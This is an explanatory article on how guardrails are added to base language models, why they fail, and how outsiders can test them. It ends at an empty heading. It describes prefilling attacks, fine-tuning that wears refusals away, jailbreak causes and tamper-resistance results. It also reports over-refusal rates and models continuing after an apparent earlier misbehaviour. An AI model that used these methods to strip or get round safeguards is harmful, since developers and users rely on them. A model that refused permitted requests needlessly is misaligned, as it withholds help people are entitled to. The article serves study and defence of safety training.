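# Guardrails on Base Language Models: How They Are Added, Why They Fail, and How Outsiders Can Test Them

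## Base models and the guardrails added to them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a huge body of text until it predicts well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. Developers then add more training, written directions, and separate programs that can stop an answer. Anything added to a base model to limit what it does is a guardrail.

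### What a base model does

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 long, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the training program gives the model only the start of a passage, and the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants" and 6% to "women", with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

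The program then computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "participants", which the model gave 8%, the loss is about 2.5; at 50%, it would have been about 0.7. After each round, the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into probabilities, to reduce the loss slightly. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode whatever helps prediction, including grammar, facts, and the falsehoods and abuse in the training text.

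To write, the model picks a token based on its prediction, adds it to the text and predicts again, until it produces a special token that marks the end.

Suppose someone types "How long should I boil an egg?" A base model might continue, "And how do I stop the shell from cracking? Readers send us these two questions every week." That is a good continuation because many pages that contain such a question look like that. A tuned model would more likely reply that a soft yolk takes about six minutes and a firm one about ten. Barolo ran the base and tuned versions of one small open model and found the same contrast. A base model may also answer the question if an answer is the most likely next text, but it isn't trained specifically to do so.

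Developers usually make their additions in the order below, though many use only one of the two methods that learn from preferences.

| Addition | What it changes | When it acts | How quickly a developer can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, on example answers | The model's weights | In training; the effect is then present in every answer | Slowly: more training, then fresh tests |
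| Reinforcement learning, from ratings of answers | The model's weights | As above | As above |
| Direct preference optimisation, on pairs of answers | The model's weights | As above | As above |
| System prompt, written instructions placed before the user's words | The text the model continues | From the start of each conversation | Almost at once: someone edits a text |
| Filters, separate classifiers that can stop an answer | Nothing in the model | Before the answer begins, or partway through it | Within days or weeks |

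### Instruction tuning

Researchers call the three kinds of training in the table post-training. Strictly, "instruction tuning" means only the first, and the other two are preference tuning, which *Position* (2025), a paper on testing base models, lists as a separate stage. Here the term covers all three, because together they make a base model follow instructions and refuse some of them. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same calculations as pretraining but on different text. The developer collects instructions, each with a good response, and trains the model to predict the response token by token. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, was trained on roughly 13,000 such examples written by people. *Instella* (2025), which describes a small open model, reports three passes through 2.3 million examples. To teach refusal, a developer includes some requests whose "good response" is a refusal, which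 the model learns to predict in the same way.

Examples show the model what a response looks like, and leave open which of two passable responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback deals with that. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences as a score. (Another AI model can do the ranking instead.) The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Chasing the score alone could ruin the model's command of language, so developers charge it for straying. In the form that *Value Drifts* (2025) describes, training maximises the average of

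r(x, y) − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

Here r is the score for answer y to prompt x, and KL measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A larger β penalizes that movement more.

The quality of the score depends on the people who provide the ratings. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of raters as a known limitation of the method. It also lists a known limitation of the supervised stage, which is that the data is almost entirely in English.

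Direct preference optimisation achieves a similar result without a reward model or a loop of fresh answers. *WildTrace* (2026) describes its data as triples: a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For each answer, the training program calculates how much likelier the model now makes it than the reference model did, then adjusts the weights to widen the gap in favour of the preferred answer. The model therefore learns only from answers that have already been collected. In *Ministral 3* (2026), which covers the model family Barolo used for the comparison above, the developers had the current model write two new candidates for each example and a reward model rank them. They found the results significantly better than with fixed pairs.

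### One model, released twice

A developer can change a model's guardrails without changing its weights, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's release notice of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz writes that the only difference between them is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

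Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September measures the effects of individual guardrails on the preceding pair, version 5.1. A system card is a developer's own report on how it tested a model. Anthropic gave the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, with its production filters off. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of the responses were harmful. Adding the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's consumer site, reduced this to 0.47%, although the prompt is only text. Over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the developer's own rules allow, rose from 0% to 0.34%.

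That is a large effect for a few pages of instructions. However, Anthropic wrote both the prompt and the test. The requests in this part of the test were also clearly harmful or clearly benign, so the figures are little evidence of how the model handles cases in between. A business that builds its own product on the same weights doesn't get the improvement automatically, because it writes its own system prompt or uses none.

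Filters are another kind of guardrail. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal signals, and passes what the probe flags to a separate classifier model. The checks cover everything the model takes in, including files and web search results, so Anthropic warns users on its help pages that content they never typed can trigger a block. A block can also come after the answer has begun. On most interfaces, an older model then answers the blocked request instead of Fable.

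In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the filters on Fable 5.1 fired so consistently that it performed almost exactly like the older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the filters off, the same weights, called Mythos 5.1, produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against flaws in a version of the Firefox browser. Both releases have this ability, and only the filters, which are a separate program, keep it from Fable's users.

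Such a program can also be replaced quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Fable model, on 9 June 2026. In the changelog of the model's system card, dated 11 June, the company already referred to the "initial version" of one of its safeguards. Anthropic then suspended the model and had brought it back with a new classifier by 1 July (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It released new versions of the model itself on 1 September and 9 November, each ten to twelve weeks after the previous version. A developer in a hurry could retrain a model faster than that, but would have to repeat its tests on the new weights.

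In the September system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. Neither phrase can mean that the model has no guardrails, because these same weights scored the 94.67% above with no system prompt and no production filters. The restraint must therefore come from training. For tests that need a model without it, Anthropic has a helpful-only model, a version tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

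### A borderline request, from start to finish

The same system card shows how the guardrails change the model's response in a less clear-cut case, in which a user asks what dose of an illegal drug to inject.

A base model would treat the question as the opening of a document. If the most likely document is a forum thread, the next lines may well contain a number, and whether the number is right depends on what people wrote in such threads. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to begin with something close to the example answers, in which a writer declined and pointed to help. Preference training then adjusts the details. If raters preferred a refusal with some safety advice to a bare refusal, the model becomes more likely to include such advice when it refuses.

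When Anthropic tested the model without a system prompt, it declined to name the dose but gave specific details of how to make a drug injection safer. Anthropic flagged such responses as failures because of their procedural detail, although many of them actively discouraged drug use, and it calls its grading deliberately conservative. It is debatable whether these responses are failures, since a nurse at a needle exchange gives much the same advice. Anthropic reports that the claude.ai system prompt substantially reduces the pattern.

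The filters come last, and their effect is hard to predict. Anthropic built them to guard against weapons and cyberattacks, not to catch questions about drug doses. But in August 2026 it was still diverting questions on some dual-use subjects, those with both harmful and legitimate uses, from Fable 5 to another model, and toxicology was one of them. A drug-dose question worded in toxicological terms could therefore trigger the filter. Another model, with different weights and tuning, would then answer, and the user might get a different reply to the same question.

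### Training data and account rules

Two other measures are often listed with guardrails but work differently. The first is the selection of pretraining data. Anthropic cleaned and filtered the text on which it trained the 5.1 models, using classifiers among other methods. A developer can leave out dangerous material at this step so that the model doesn't learn it, whereas a guardrail leaves the knowledge in the model and makes it harder to extract. Data selection happens before the base model exists, and undoing it means going back to the training text.

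The other kind of measure is a set of rules about people. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists what customers may not do, and its verification programmes determine who may use Mythos. These rules apply to accounts, so a company can turn an applicant away or close an account without changing the model. In practice the two kinds of measure work together. The difference between Fable and Mythos is in their filters, but an account rule determines which of the two a person can use.

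### The limits of the word "layer"

Engineers often call guardrails layers, a word that suggests each one works separately and can be removed without affecting the rest. That description fits filters well, since Anthropic can switch them off and measure the model without them, as it did for the figures above.

A system prompt is a guardrail that can be deleted without changing the model's weights. It works only because earlier training made the model follow instructions, so it is only as reliable as that training. A base model, which lacks this training, would treat "do not give medical doses" as the start of a document about medical doses and continue writing it.

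Instruction tuning changes the model itself rather than adding a separate part to it. Barolo stresses that supervised fine-tuning updates all of the model's parameters, and preference training then adjusts the same parameters further. The weights that make a refusal more likely also store what the model knows about chemistry and French. Developers don't always train for safety separately, either. The final stage of the Instella recipe trains for helpful, accurate and safe answers in a single pass. Trained refusals can't be switched off, so testing without them requires a different version of the model. The changes made by tuning may be small, but their depth has to be measured.

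Some developers instead freeze the original weights and train a few small added matrices, called adapters, which they can later swap or remove. Barolo describes this method as the practical standard for people who customise a finished model but lack the means to retrain all of it.

The failure rates of two guardrails can be multiplied to get a combined rate only if the guardrails fail independently. For example, if a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers, one harmful request in 400 would succeed if the failures were independent. A system prompt does not fail independently of the model's tuning, because it works through the tuned weights and shares their blind spots. A filter has its own weights and may do better, but its developer still has to train it on examples, and a request unlike anything in the tuning data may well be unlike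 anything in the filter's data too.

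## How much instruction tuning changes the base model

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned a base model into a competent assistant with about 750,000. They trained a 65-billion-weight model on 1,000 prompts, each paired with one carefully chosen answer, and used no ratings. Crowd workers compared the tuned model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of GPT-4, then the leading model, and judged the tuned model's answers as good or better in 43% of cases.

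The team was testing what it called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune it, as it was here for recipes, travel plans and parenting advice.

Refusals are a harder case. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed an assistant partly or fully declining a request. The tuned model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The examples seem to have taught it how to phrase a refusal, but much less about when to refuse.

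### The size of the change in bytes

The 2023 hypothesis left "knowledge" and "format" undefined, and critics made use of the gap. If the knowledge is already in the base model, they argued, a few examples should bring the model to its best performance, and on many tasks they don't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a length. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

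C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain compressed training examples, a small adapter or just a prompt. Its length doesn't include the model or standard software libraries. Restated this way, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can call a pretrained model.

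Some of the programs are very short. The base version of Olmo 3 32B, an open model, solved fewer than 30% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised this to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Precise instruction-following took larger programs, with the best scores requiring slightly over a megabyte.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared smaller models before and after post-training. The base models could reach high scores, but only with programs ranging from about half a megabyte to six gigabytes. The tuned versions gained little from programs larger than about a kilobyte. Tuning had made it much easier to get results the base models could already produce with larger programs. This may be partly because the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training.

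These lengths are upper bounds, since no method can guarantee finding the shortest program. The new definition answers the critics partly by incorporating their point, since the target score is now part of the claim. The team also declines to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. These changes make the hypothesis easier to measure but harder to refute.

The evidence is also limited for guardrails because none of the tasks involved refusing anything. Although a short program shows that tuning adds little information, tuning could still change behaviour a lot, since one bit is enough to turn a yes into a no.

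Some evidence suggests that tuning changes more than format. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted them. Base models did better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The tuned models' most probable answer also matched people's answers less often, so tuning did more than raise the probability of answers that were already most likely. The effect is small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

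### Where in an answer the change lies

To find out where tuning acts, researchers compare the two models token by token. The usual measure is KL divergence, the quantity that developers already use in training to charge a model for straying from its starting point. For one position in an answer it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

where P(w) is the probability that the tuned model gives to token w, Q(w) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole list of tokens. The unit is the nat. If the models agree exactly, the divergence is zero.

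Suppose, for simplicity, that the first word of an answer either opens a refusal or doesn't. The tuned model gives the refusal word a probability of 0.96, and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.90), or about 2.05 nats. Later in the answer, when both models are partway through the same sentence, they give the next word probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50, and the divergence is about 0.001 nats.

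Real models showed much the same pattern. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and calculated the divergence between the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token position. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. They called this shallow safety alignment.

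The team then tested whether starting the answer with a set opening could reduce harmful answers without tuning. Without an opening, the base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, although nobody had trained either model to refuse. This happens because people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do the thing, and base models are trained on a great deal of human writing. The exact wording mattered, since this was the most effective of five openings and the other four left between 2.7% and 16.4% of answers harmful.

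Instruction tuning can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of that token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If the first probability is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks safe in an ordinary test. But if an answer does begin with that token, the model still has a 0.9 probability of completing it. Qi and colleagues found that once the first few tokens were harmful, the tuned models' failure rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

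*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) identified the 50 tokens that tuning had promoted most in answers to harmful questions. Many are ordinary words, such as "I", "or" and "can". Raising the scores of these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the promoted tokens increased harmful answers only to 41.5%. Wang, Shi and colleagues interpret their findings as strong dependence on a few words, but the small effect of blocking those words suggests that the model could often avoid a harmful answer without them.

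### Why training rewards the shortcut

Part of the cause is how people write example answers. When they mean to refuse, they do so at once; they don't give half the instructions for a burglary and then refuse. The training data therefore contains refusals almost only at the start of answers. The wording is also repetitive. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the tuned Llama-2-7B 50 harmful requests in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

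Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because the reward model scores only what the language model writes. Once the model has learnt to open with a refusal, it almost never produces an answer that starts badly, so there are almost no such answers to penalize. The penalty for moving away from the starting model adds to the problem because, as Gu and colleagues point out, it makes changing the few tokens that determine the rest of the answer the best strategy.

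The training calculation contributes to the same pattern. At each position, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.10, the push is 0.90. If it gives a word in the middle of the refusal 0.98, because the sentence is by then predictable, the push is 0.02, so the first word gets 45 times as large a push.

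Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Suppose that after some point in an answer the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. Then the sensitivity of its predictions to changes in the weights is at most a constant times √(2ε), which approaches zero as ε does. In two Llama models they measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, below the near-certainty the proof assumes. The proof also covers only the start of training. It explains why training changes the predictions of later tokens less, but does not show that it leaves them unchanged.

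The tendency to carry on as before keeps an ordinary answer on topic, and it operates at every position in the answer. Lyu and colleagues therefore argue that protecting the opening isn't enough, even if developers extend the protected part. An answer can still go wrong later, and a model that has only learnt to begin well hasn't been trained to stop when that happens.

### Attempts to deepen refusals

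Ordinary training data lacks answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal, because nobody would naturally write them. Qi and colleagues trained the tuned Llama-2-7B further on artificial examples. When an answer had already begun badly, the model failed in 42% to 57% of cases before this training and in 3% to 5% afterwards. It also diverged more from the base model at later tokens than before. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and it still failed nearly a fifth of the time on one other kind of attack.

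Researchers have since used other methods to extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides safety training into stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, ordinary training lowered each token's log-probability by an average of 3.3, making the token about 27 times less likely. Staged training lowered it by 9.0, a factor of about 8,000.

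Results vary widely between models. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average failure rate after a bad start from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but one of them, Llama3-8B, still failed more than 83% of the time. The method was designed for a different kind of attack, and the paper suggests that some models may need training on bad starts specifically.

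A more recent approach is to have the model reason about a request before it answers. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training for models that write out their reasoning. The trained model's divergence from its starting point stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on harmful requests, but is very low on general questions. This is close to what a developer would want, because the training mainly changes how the model handles harmful requests.

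Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that the start of an answer decides the rest, and use this by having their models first write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. Training changes the model mostly in the assessment, which is longer than the first few tokens. Over five sets of harmful conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the written instruction to assess first had raised the share to 71.8% before any training.

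The intervention also increased over-refusal. On a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in the Llama model and from 7.2% to 26.4% in the Qwen model. On a harder set, both models refused more than half of the requests. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, which is difficult to reconcile with these figures. Making refusal deeper doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, and deciding which requests should trigger it is a separate problem.

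### How later fine-tuning wears refusals away

Many businesses fine-tune an instruction-tuned model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. An external auditor with enough access can also use fine-tuning as a test.

If refusals depend on a few tokens, a little training can undo them. Qi and colleagues trained the tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful material. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of their instructions before this training, 22.4% after two steps (two adjustments of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The mechanism that made the refusals shallow also helps remove them. The tuned model gives a compliant opening very little probability, so the loss and the resulting push on the weights are largest at exactly the positions where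 tuning had made its changes.

Harmless data can have a similar but weaker and much less consistent effect. When the same team fine-tuned the Llama model to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same fine-tuning barely changed the tuned Gemma model's rate (2.0% against 1.8%).

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on only ordinary, harmless data at a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The table covers the main part of the experiment, in which they trained seven of the models three times on each dataset.

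| Harmless training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusals, out of 21 | Median rise in harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3 | A few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 | A few points at most |

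One of the eight models, Llama-3.1-8B, refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, it began to set out a plan, but after 1,600 maths problems it still refused. A plausible reason is that general instruction data trains a model to begin every kind of answer helpfully, whereas maths problems cover only a narrow range of openings. But Cao and colleagues do not establish the cause, and the pattern has exceptions. Maths weakened refusals in all three versions of OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial losses after fine-tuning on the same maths problems, in Gemma-2-2B and in the same Llama model that kept refusing in Cao's tests. Differences in the length or strength of the training could explain the disagreement.

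Chance also affects the results. Three training runs on the same model and data, differing only in their random starting values, gave rates typically 5 points apart and in one case 26. A business that has tested one fine-tuned version for refusals therefore can't assume the next will behave the same way, even if it repeats the same training procedure.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a theory of why earlier tuning is so easy to reverse. It splits the effect of each training step into a pull from the new data and a rebound that comes from the model's existing tendencies. In the simplest version of the formula, the rebound away from good behaviour grows with the sum of the squared probabilities of the tokens that begin a good answer. That sum is 1 if every refusal opens with "I" and 0.1 if ten openings are equally likely. By this reasoning, the uniform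 refusals that Gu's team found in Llama-2-7B would be especially easy to undo, and training on more varied refusals should make the behaviour last longer.

### What the model still represents

A model that has stopped refusing might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might distinguish them as well as before and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues used probes to test which was true. They trained each probe to tell the two kinds of request apart in the original model, froze it, and applied it to the fine-tuned versions at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer.

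At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, however, the distance between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Within each model, the distance shrank more in every version with weakened refusals than in any of the others.

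The result at the end of the request is near-perfect in part because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which the probes could partly tell apart. On requests from other sources, the weakened models kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer, so the contrast between the two positions was smaller but still clear. Probes only detect what information is present, and the team doesn't claim that the shift before the answer causes the loss of refusals.

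*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that turns recognition of harm into a refusal, a causal claim that Cao's team avoids. This would also explain why refusals can come back quickly. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models that had lost their good behaviour relearnt it faster than they had first learnt it.

Studies outside safety also suggest that tuning changes how a model uses what it represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open base models with their tuned versions. Probes could detect whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' own answers did not distinguish the two, and tuning made the answers worse on average. Tuning instead improved answers about negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France". In every model, probes could detect whether these statements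 were true, but several base models answered badly until they were tuned.

These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis in that the representation of the text survived largely intact. They fit less well with the idea that tuning only makes surface changes late in the network, because Laubrock traced the worsened judgements of authorship to weights in the early layers. He found this in two models whose developers had published each stage of training.

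### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

If fine-tuning does its damage in the opening tokens of a response, a provider can limit how much it changes them. Qi and colleagues tested a training formula that heavily penalises changes to the first five tokens and barely penalises changes to the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the Llama model gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary formula. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the figure was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The restriction lowered the Llama model's score on maths problems from 41.7% to 37.4%.

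Wang and colleagues apply the restriction by word instead of by position, holding the model's confidence in its safety tokens at the original level wherever they might occur in an answer. Across four families of small open models, with up to a tenth of the training data harmful, the method kept failure rates to 6–9% on one set of harmful requests and 14–30% on another. A failure rate near 30% would be poor for a commercial product.

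These methods work only if whoever runs the training chooses to use them. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose a restriction on every customer, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. For open-weight models, the refusals would have to withstand training by someone trying to remove them.

So far, defences meant to survive further training don't withstand much of it. Papers introducing new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for such claims, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that this work is promising but that the defences have proved hard to make robust.

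Some researchers have turned to filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data instead. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered text resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, although it concedes that this is not much in absolute terms. An October 2026 reply, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, disputed even that. Two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to the same training step, because their weights express the same function in different ways. The reply reports that changing only how an unfiltered model's weights express its function took little compute and gave the model the same apparent resistance. If the reply is right, a count of training steps is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

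Developers of open-weight models seldom publish hostile fine-tuning tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported that it had run such tests before releasing the model.

### From small open models to the frontier

Most of the refusal measurements above come from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the best-known come from models that were already available in 2024. The causes should apply more widely, because training on refusals written in the usual way, with the usual training methods, rewards the shortcut whoever the developer is. The size of the effect may differ, though, because a developer that knows about the shortcut can train against it.

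Evidence from closed models suggests that guardrails have improved. In October 2025, *Any-Depth Alignment* reported that a version of Claude still produced harmful text once an answer had begun badly, and that an added method restored refusals in over 95% of such cases. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead tested whether a model that appears to have already misbehaved will continue. GPT-5.2 did not continue about 94% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the result better than model size did. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger than Claude 4.5 Haiku but was released slightly earlier, the figure was 76%.

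These figures are encouraging, but they cover misaligned actions rather than answers to harmful requests, and several successors to these models have since come out. Most of the models also did not mention the earlier misbehaviour, even when they stopped it.

It is less clear whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in frontier models. Cao and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters and no fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and their claims about behaviour exclude models that reason before answering. Many current models do reason first, so the opening words of the visible answer may no longer determine whether they refuse.

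The token-by-token comparison would help settle how deep the refusals go, but it requires the probabilities from both the tuned model and its base model. Developers of closed models generally release neither in full.

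## Why trained refusals misjudge unusual requests

A model has to decide which requests to refuse, however deep its refusals go. The decision is often easy, such as answering a request for a recipe or refusing to help plan a neighbour's poisoning. It is hard in edge cases, where the developer's rule is unclear, training examples are sparse, or two trained aims conflict.

Suppose someone writes, "I'm a nurse. How much of this painkiller would kill an adult?" If the developer allows medical information but forbids help with suicide, the two rules conflict. Nurses need the figure to keep doses well below it, but the model can't check that the writer is a nurse.

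Sparse training examples cause a different problem. A mother might write in Quechua that her son has swallowed a farm chemical, which she calls by its local name, and ask how much is dangerous. The model may have learnt enough Quechua in pretraining to understand her message, but nobody wrote a careful answer in Quechua for its instruction tuning. It might treat the message as an emergency or as a question about poisoning people.

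Developers train models to be supportive and to protect people's health. When a user who has decided to stop taking a prescribed medicine asks for encouragement, an answer that does one may fail to do the other.

### Competing objectives and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced failures of safety training to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training uses far less varied text than pretraining, so the model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover.

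To test the idea, they wrote requests designed around each cause and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models. The requests drew harmful answers on all 32 topics in a set adapted from the two developers' own red-teaming, and on over 96% of all the topics tried. The developers had used examples like those 32 in safety training, but the refusals did not carry over to unfamiliar forms of the same request. Both models are now obsolete, but the causes lie in the method of training, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental evidence for uneven coverage.

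Competition between aims is partly a matter of arithmetic. Human feedback has several dimensions, but standard reinforcement learning compresses them into one number, as *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, points out. In a simplified version, the score for an answer is

score = w × safety + (1 − w) × helpfulness

where w is the weight the developer gives to safety. Say that a full answer to the nurse rates 9 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and a refusal rates 1 and 9. With w at 0.5, the answer wins by 6.5 to 5. With w at 0.7, the refusal wins by 6.6 to 5.5. Changing the weight changes the result for everyone who sends that question, whether or not they are nurses. The survey warns that simply giving more weight to safety often makes models "overly safe", with more refusals and less useful answers.

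Evidence about how unevenly safety training covers different languages is limited. Wei and colleagues noted that developers claimed their safety training carried over across languages, and advised caution about how far it would do so. The harmful-response rates in Anthropic's September system card come from requests in seven languages, so they are a weak guide to how the same model would treat a question in another language, such as Quechua or Amharic.

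### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

A model that misjudges a request may refuse one it should answer (over-refusal) or give help that the developer's rules forbid (harmful compliance). Harmful compliance can occur even when the user isn't malicious. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes requests that are meant to be harmless but carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

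Reducing one error tends to increase the other because harmful and harmless requests can look alike. If 1,000 people send the nurse's question in the same words and ten of them mean to hurt someone, a model that receives only those words has to treat all 1,000 the same way. Answering helps ten people do harm, and refusing turns away 990 who had a good reason to ask.

Which is worse depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of helping with a harmful one and B the cost of refusing a harmless one, refusal is the better choice when

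p × H > (1 − p) × B

For the 1,000 askers, p is 0.01, so refusing makes sense only if a harmful answer is at least 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. Harmful answers about weapons that could kill thousands plainly meet that threshold, so a developer can reasonably accept many needless refusals on that subject. The same caution about household medicines would mostly hurt the people it was meant to protect.

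Training methods for small open reasoning models show the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared two existing methods. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. R2D made models refuse most harmful requests but often substantially increased wrongful refusals. The paper's own method balanced the two goals better than either, though it still caused noticeable over-refusal in some settings. The trade-off can therefore be reduced, and a model that interprets requests more accurately should make fewer errors of both kinds.

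Another approach is to train the model to give partial or general answers, rather than only complying or refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, using a method it calls safe completions, which teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The nurse might get an explanation of how hospitals set maximum doses and the number of a poisons line. This helps when part of an answer is harmless, but it makes errors harder to count, because someone must judge how much detail is too much.

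### A benchmark of biology requests

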